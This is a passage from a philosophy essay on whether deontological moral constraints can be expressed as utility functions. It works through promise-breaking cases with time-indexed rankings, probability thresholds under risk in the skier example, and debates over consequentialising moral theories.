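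Brown also rejects the attempt to save constraints by giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes. There is no fixed way to compare an outcome from Abe's point of view with one from Bert's, so many combined rankings fit the constraint equally well, and there is no single "good" that everyone is supposed to maximise. The table of the woman's utilities at breakfast and at nine o'clock had the same problem. Brown's argument is a reason not to call such a theory consequentialist, but Abe can still have his own utility function.

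### One promise today or two tomorrow

Even a separate utility function for each person may not be enough. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, describes Sylvia, who has promised to do something for César now and something for Asha and Beth next week. An unforeseen complication forces her to break either her promise to César or the other two. Suppose the promise to César falls due on Monday and the others on Tuesday.

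Suppose Sylvia must not break a promise today, even to prevent herself from breaking two tomorrow. On Monday, she must then rank breaking two promises on Tuesday above breaking one on Monday. One utility function that gives this ranking assigns −10 to each promise broken on the day she ranks the options and −1 to each promise broken on any other day. The table shows the results of applying this function on three days.

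| Day on which she judges | Keeping Monday's promise and breaking two on Tuesday | Breaking Monday's promise and keeping two on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −2 | −1 |
| Monday | −2 | −10 |
| Tuesday | −20 | −1 |

On Sunday she plans to break her promise to César the next day, and she would even have a reason to hide her car keys so that she couldn't reach him. On Monday she keeps the promise, and on Tuesday she wishes she hadn't, although she has learned nothing new. A utility function for this rule must be indexed to a person and a time, and its rankings shift as a present-biased person's do. In the beta-delta model, with δ equal to 1, she would keep Monday's promise only if β were below 0.5. If the rule required her to keep it no matter how many promises she would break later, later breaches could count only as tie-breakers.

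The resemblance to present bias doesn't prove that Sylvia is irrational, because a present-biased person takes something she wants now, while Sylvia is keeping a promise to César that is due now. But she too applies the same formula every day and still reverses her plan.

Deontologists can avoid the reversal by telling each person to break as few promises as possible over her whole life. Under this rule, Sylvia breaks her promise to César and ranks her options the same way on all three days. Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues that widely accepted requirements of consistent choice imply a duty of this kind. Hammerton supports maximising rules for another reason. A flat rule against breaking promises does not help Sylvia choose, since both her options violate it.

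One might object that Sylvia still wrongs César. Hammerton replies that any blame she deserves is for something she did earlier, such as carelessly making promises she couldn't keep. If she confesses in advance and César forgives her, she seems to deserve no further blame when the day comes. This reply is less convincing when the complication was nobody's fault, because Sylvia then did nothing wrong earlier but still seems to owe César something, as Ross would say.

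A duty to minimise one's own breaches is also much harder to accept for killing than for promises. Suppose a man planted a bomb that will kill five people tomorrow, and he can stop it only by pushing an innocent passer-by onto it today. He would then kill one person instead of five. Many people who would let Sylvia break one promise to keep two would not let him do this. Constraints are usually defended by saying that each person has a reason not to kill but no reason to minimise killing in general. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) points out that this defence gives no guidance when the same person would commit all the killings. Steuwer, in *Constraints You and Your Victims*, bases constraints on a person's relation to each would-be victim, and argues that this explains why people may not minimise their own violations. If he is right about killing, the reversal in the table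 returns.

### Redescribing the broken promise

Sylvia could have a single utility function if outcomes were redescribed to include her purpose. Suppose a breach committed to prevent other breaches counts as −10 and any other breach as −1. Keeping Monday's promise then scores −2 and breaking it scores −10, whoever is judging and on whatever day. Hammerton discusses Tom Dougherty's similar proposal that everyone must ensure that nobody breaks a promise to stop others from breaking more promises. Distinguishing breaches by their purpose seems to pass Broome's test, since sacrificing César's claim to protect other people's is a plausible reason to think the outcome worse.

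However, the original problem can recur. Suppose Sylvia will commit two of these especially bad breaches on Tuesday unless she commits one on Monday. Two score −20 and one scores −10, so by this function she should commit the one. A defender could add a still larger penalty for breaches that prevent breaches of this kind, but someone could then construct the same case with those.

The description could instead include who is judging and when. That approach could fit any rule, so it would be as uninformative as the function made of ones and zeros. Sylvia might also treat "I am breaking a promise now" as the same bad outcome whenever it happens. She would then use the same formula all her life, but her rankings of Monday's and Tuesday's breaches would still change because "now" refers to a different day each time she applies it.

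### Rules under risk

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith describe a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose an absolute rule forbids killing an innocent person but allows killing someone who is deliberately attacking others. Nobody is certain whether the skier means to cause the avalanche.

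If a rule against shooting innocent people forbids shooting whenever there is any chance that the person is innocent, a similar rule against punishing the innocent would prevent courts from punishing anyone. If the rule forbids shooting only when the person is certainly innocent, it will almost never apply. A natural compromise is a threshold, such as allowing someone to shoot if the chance of innocence is below 5 per cent.

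Now suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The threshold allows shooting either one alone. But it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent. Someone who shoots one and then the other therefore does something impermissible, even though each shooting is permissible on its own.

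She could treat the two shootings as a single plan and shoot only one skier. But it is hard to say where such a plan ends. If a judge had to add up the risks over her career, and each conviction carried a 4 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person, she would pass the threshold after two convictions. After 17, she would more likely than not have punished someone innocent.

Another reply applies the threshold to each potential victim separately. Each skier can complain only about the risk to himself, which is below 5 per cent, so she may shoot both. This reply avoids the conflict and fits the idea that constraints protect individuals. It is harder to accept when there are many potential victims. If a thousand suspected attackers each had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the rule would not forbid killing them all with one bomb, even though about 40 of them would probably be innocent.

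*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) argues that absolutist theories can give enough guidance under risk if people ignore small enough chances of violating a duty. But small chances can add up to a large one, so this approach also has to specify which acts to consider together.

The conflict disappears if the rule has a large but finite weight. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 50 people die. Leaving aside the lives of guilty skiers, a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 2 lives, and shooting the skier saves 10. Each shooting therefore has an expected benefit of 8 lives, and the two together have 16. Unlike a probability threshold, expected losses add up across separate acts, which is a good reason for Lazar to want a ranking that works with decision theory. But the rule is no longer absolute, because she may kill someone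 she knows to be innocent when 51 lives are at stake.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

Even a utility function that always gives the right verdicts may leave out why an act is wrong. The forum post *Deontology for Consequentialists* compares this to defining animals with kidneys as animals with spines. If every animal that has one also has the other, the definition picks out the right animals but misses what having kidneys means. Likewise, a deontologist may think lying is wrong because people have a right to the truth, a reason that need not involve comparing outcomes.

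Schroeder argues in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that deontologists can lose something when they consequentialise their theory. Frances Kamm, for example, bases constraints on the idea that people are inviolable. How many people are violated depends on what others do, but nobody can make a person more or less inviolable, so a function that counts violations as bad doesn't capture what Kamm values. The resulting rankings of outcomes may also be hard to believe. To reproduce a strict rule against lying, a woman has to treat her lie today as many times worse than the same lie told by someone else, or by herself next week.

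Dreier thinks the two versions of a theory differ only in notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit do. In his view, people have no idea of a good outcome substantial enough to differ from their idea of what to choose. But his comparison covers only which acts are right, not why, since two people can agree about every act and still disagree about what makes acts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who maximises pleasure because he believes that God, being good, wants him to. If he became convinced that God wanted cruelty, he would have to approve of cruelty, whereas an ordinary utilitarian would not.

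The objection bears more on whether consequentialism is true than on whether a utility function exists. The number assigned to an option gives only its place in a ranking, not the reason for that place.

The German philosopher Nida-Rümelin (2005) accepts this in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik* ("Decision Theory and Ethics"). He rejects consequentialism, both as a moral theory and as a theory of rational action, but holds that a rational deontologist still maximises what he calls subjective value. Suppose a woman can choose among three acts, each of which leads with certainty to a different state of the world. She likes the first state best, then the second, then the third. The first act is theft, however, and she chooses the second because she believes stealing is wrong. Standard decision theory identifies each act with its results, so it does not allow for someone who prefers the first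 state but the second act. Nida-Rümelin thinks she is not being irrational. If she ranks the second act above the third and the third above the theft, her ranking of acts is complete and transitive, and utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent it.

This is optimising only in a thin sense, because she doesn't use the numbers to decide. They summarise what she has decided, partly by following a rule. It is a good answer to the claim that following rules is inconsistent in itself. Nida-Rümelin also allows that stealing may be justified if the alternative is starvation, so his rule need not break the continuity axiom. But the axioms he relies on apply to preferences at one time, so they don't rule out the reversal in Sylvia's ranking, which is complete and transitive on both Sunday and Monday.

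### How deontologists and utilitarians compare on consistency

Many philosophers have found moral constraints paradoxical, apart from any difficulty in writing them as a utility function. If every violation of a right is equally bad, it is odd to forbid one violation that would prevent five. A common reply is that each person's task is to obey moral norms, not to maximise how often people obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology connects this with the idea that each person must make sure her own conduct is moral. Christopher Howard objects that consequentialised versions of this idea are self-indulgent, because they base the wrongness of killing on the killer's preference for clean hands and not on the value of the victim. Portmore answers that respect for the victim can be why the agent ought to have that preference. Either way, the common reply removes the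 paradox only by allowing what counts as best to differ from person to person.

Utilitarians don't have this problem. If everyone's welfare can be measured on a common scale, they have one ranking for all agents, and at least one of a finite number of options is always best. Deontologists with several duties may have no such ranking. Suppose Sylvia's promises to César, Asha and Beth all fall due at the same moment, and she can keep either her promise to César or her promises to the other two. An absolute rule against breaking promises would condemn both options, while a rule to break as few promises as possible would favour Asha and Beth. Ross would leave the choice to her judgement, which avoids the dilemma but doesn't guarantee that she would judge the same way next week.

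But a preference utilitarian still has to combine wishes that may change between Sunday and Monday. Sylvia doesn't have to, because her duty to César depends on what he has agreed to. If he tells her on Monday morning not to bother, she is free to help the others. But if César had asked her on Sunday to ignore anything he said on Monday, much as the Russian nobleman asked his wife, the rule that people should keep their promises wouldn't determine which request to follow.
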